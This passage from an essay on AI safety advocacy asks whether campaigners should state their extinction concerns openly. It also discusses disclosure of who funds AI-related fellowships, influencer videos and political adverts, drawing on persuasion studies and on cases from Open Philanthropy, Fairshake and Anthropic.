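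Some of the guide's advice could lead advocates into a subtler kind of evasion. It suggests that worries about unemployment are often really worries about losing control over one's life, and so lead naturally to a discussion of losing human control over AI. That may be true for some people, but a man who is afraid of losing his house is worried about money, and he will notice if an advocate keeps treating that worry as if it were about control.

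Soares and the Center for AI Safety both want advocates to name extinction plainly, so their approaches would lead to much the same message in a long conversation. The difference matters much more in short formats. An advocate who starts with jobs can still get to extinction in a 45-minute briefing, but not in a 30-second advert. A campaign can make up for this by putting its main reason at the top of the web page the advert links to, where interested viewers will find it.

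### When motives seem hidden

Transformer argues that the AI safety movement's preference for working behind closed doors made it look secretive and led to distrust "from all sides". A former Biden official said that the left in Washington sees effective altruists as devils, while Silicon Valley puts them one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a senator known for attacking big business. So some people think the movement is a front for the AI companies, and others think it is the companies' enemy. Both suspicions are easier to hold about people who rarely explain themselves in public. But secrecy may not be the main cause, since many people in Washington and Silicon Valley also disagree with what effective altruists want.

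Funding can arouse suspicion even when it is disclosed. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder where Claire Zabel worked, was helping to pay for AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so a determined reader could have found this out, but critics still worried that the specialists would steer lawmakers towards distant dangers and away from present ones. A grants database also does little to inform voters who don't know to look in it.

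Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund AI specialists in Senate offices through a similar programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In both cases an interested party helped to pay people who advise lawmakers, and the defence was that the donor didn't direct their work. Anyone who accepts that defence for one programme has to consider it for the other.

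Payments to video creators are harder to spot. In August 2025 Wired reported that a programme called Chorus was offering left-leaning American influencers up to $8,000 a month with money from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large political non-profit, under contracts that restricted what they could disclose. Several of those involved objected to the article and said that nobody controlled what they posted. Followers still wanted to know about the money so that they could judge the creators' independence for themselves.

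AI campaigns pay creators too. By Andrea's count, creators with a combined 20 million-plus subscribers published 14 videos with ControlAI. American consumer rules require creators to disclose when a company pays them to promote a product, but the rules generally don't cover payments for political opinions. A campaign that wants to pass the test will have to go further than the rules require and have the creator name the sponsor at the start of the video and say what the sponsor wants. Viewers can then see whether the creator disagrees with the sponsor, as Hank Green does.

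Experiments on persuasion suggest that such openness can make a message less persuasive. In a 1979 study by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students heard a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. Telling them beforehand that the speech was meant to persuade them made it less effective, but only if the exams would affect them personally. An announcement that "this video is meant to change your mind about AI" could have the same effect on workers who fear for their jobs.

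A message can lose influence when people learn who funded it. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advert by a political group, and it did less damage to the candidate among viewers who were told about the group's donors. Audiences also trust speakers more when they seem to have nothing to gain. In a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, people found a speaker more sincere and more persuasive if he argued against what his audience wanted to hear. This may help explain why an AI company's own employees are effective when they call for limits on its work.

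None of these experiments tested how people react when they learn that a campaigner who talks about jobs or children is mainly worried about extinction. They may react less harshly than they would to a financial motive, since wanting everyone to survive isn't corrupt. Or they may feel that she thought they were too stupid to understand the real argument.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving out extinction gains a campaign 1 point of support if the public never finds out and loses it 7 points if the public does. Leaving it out then raises expected support only if the chance of discovery is below one in eight. Advocates who face political committees with over $100 million to spend should expect someone to look. The calculation also excludes the damage to other advocates, who will have to answer for the campaign even if they were open from the start.

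Industry-funded campaigns should face the same test. García Martínez writes that technology companies and investors are mobilising up to $200 million against politicians they consider unhelpful to AI, and that the cryptocurrency industry used the strategy first. In the 2024 Senate primary in California, Fairshake, a committee funded by crypto companies, spent about $10 million on adverts that attacked Representative Katie Porter without mentioning cryptocurrency. The law required Fairshake to put its name on the adverts, but few voters could have guessed from the name what it wanted. Many would probably have felt misled on learning who funded the adverts and why.

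Companies that favour regulation should be open too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. The donation was public, but a voter who sees one of the group's adverts about protecting children probably won't know that an AI company helped pay for it. She might still vote for the candidate if the advert disclosed this, and the group should be willing to test that.
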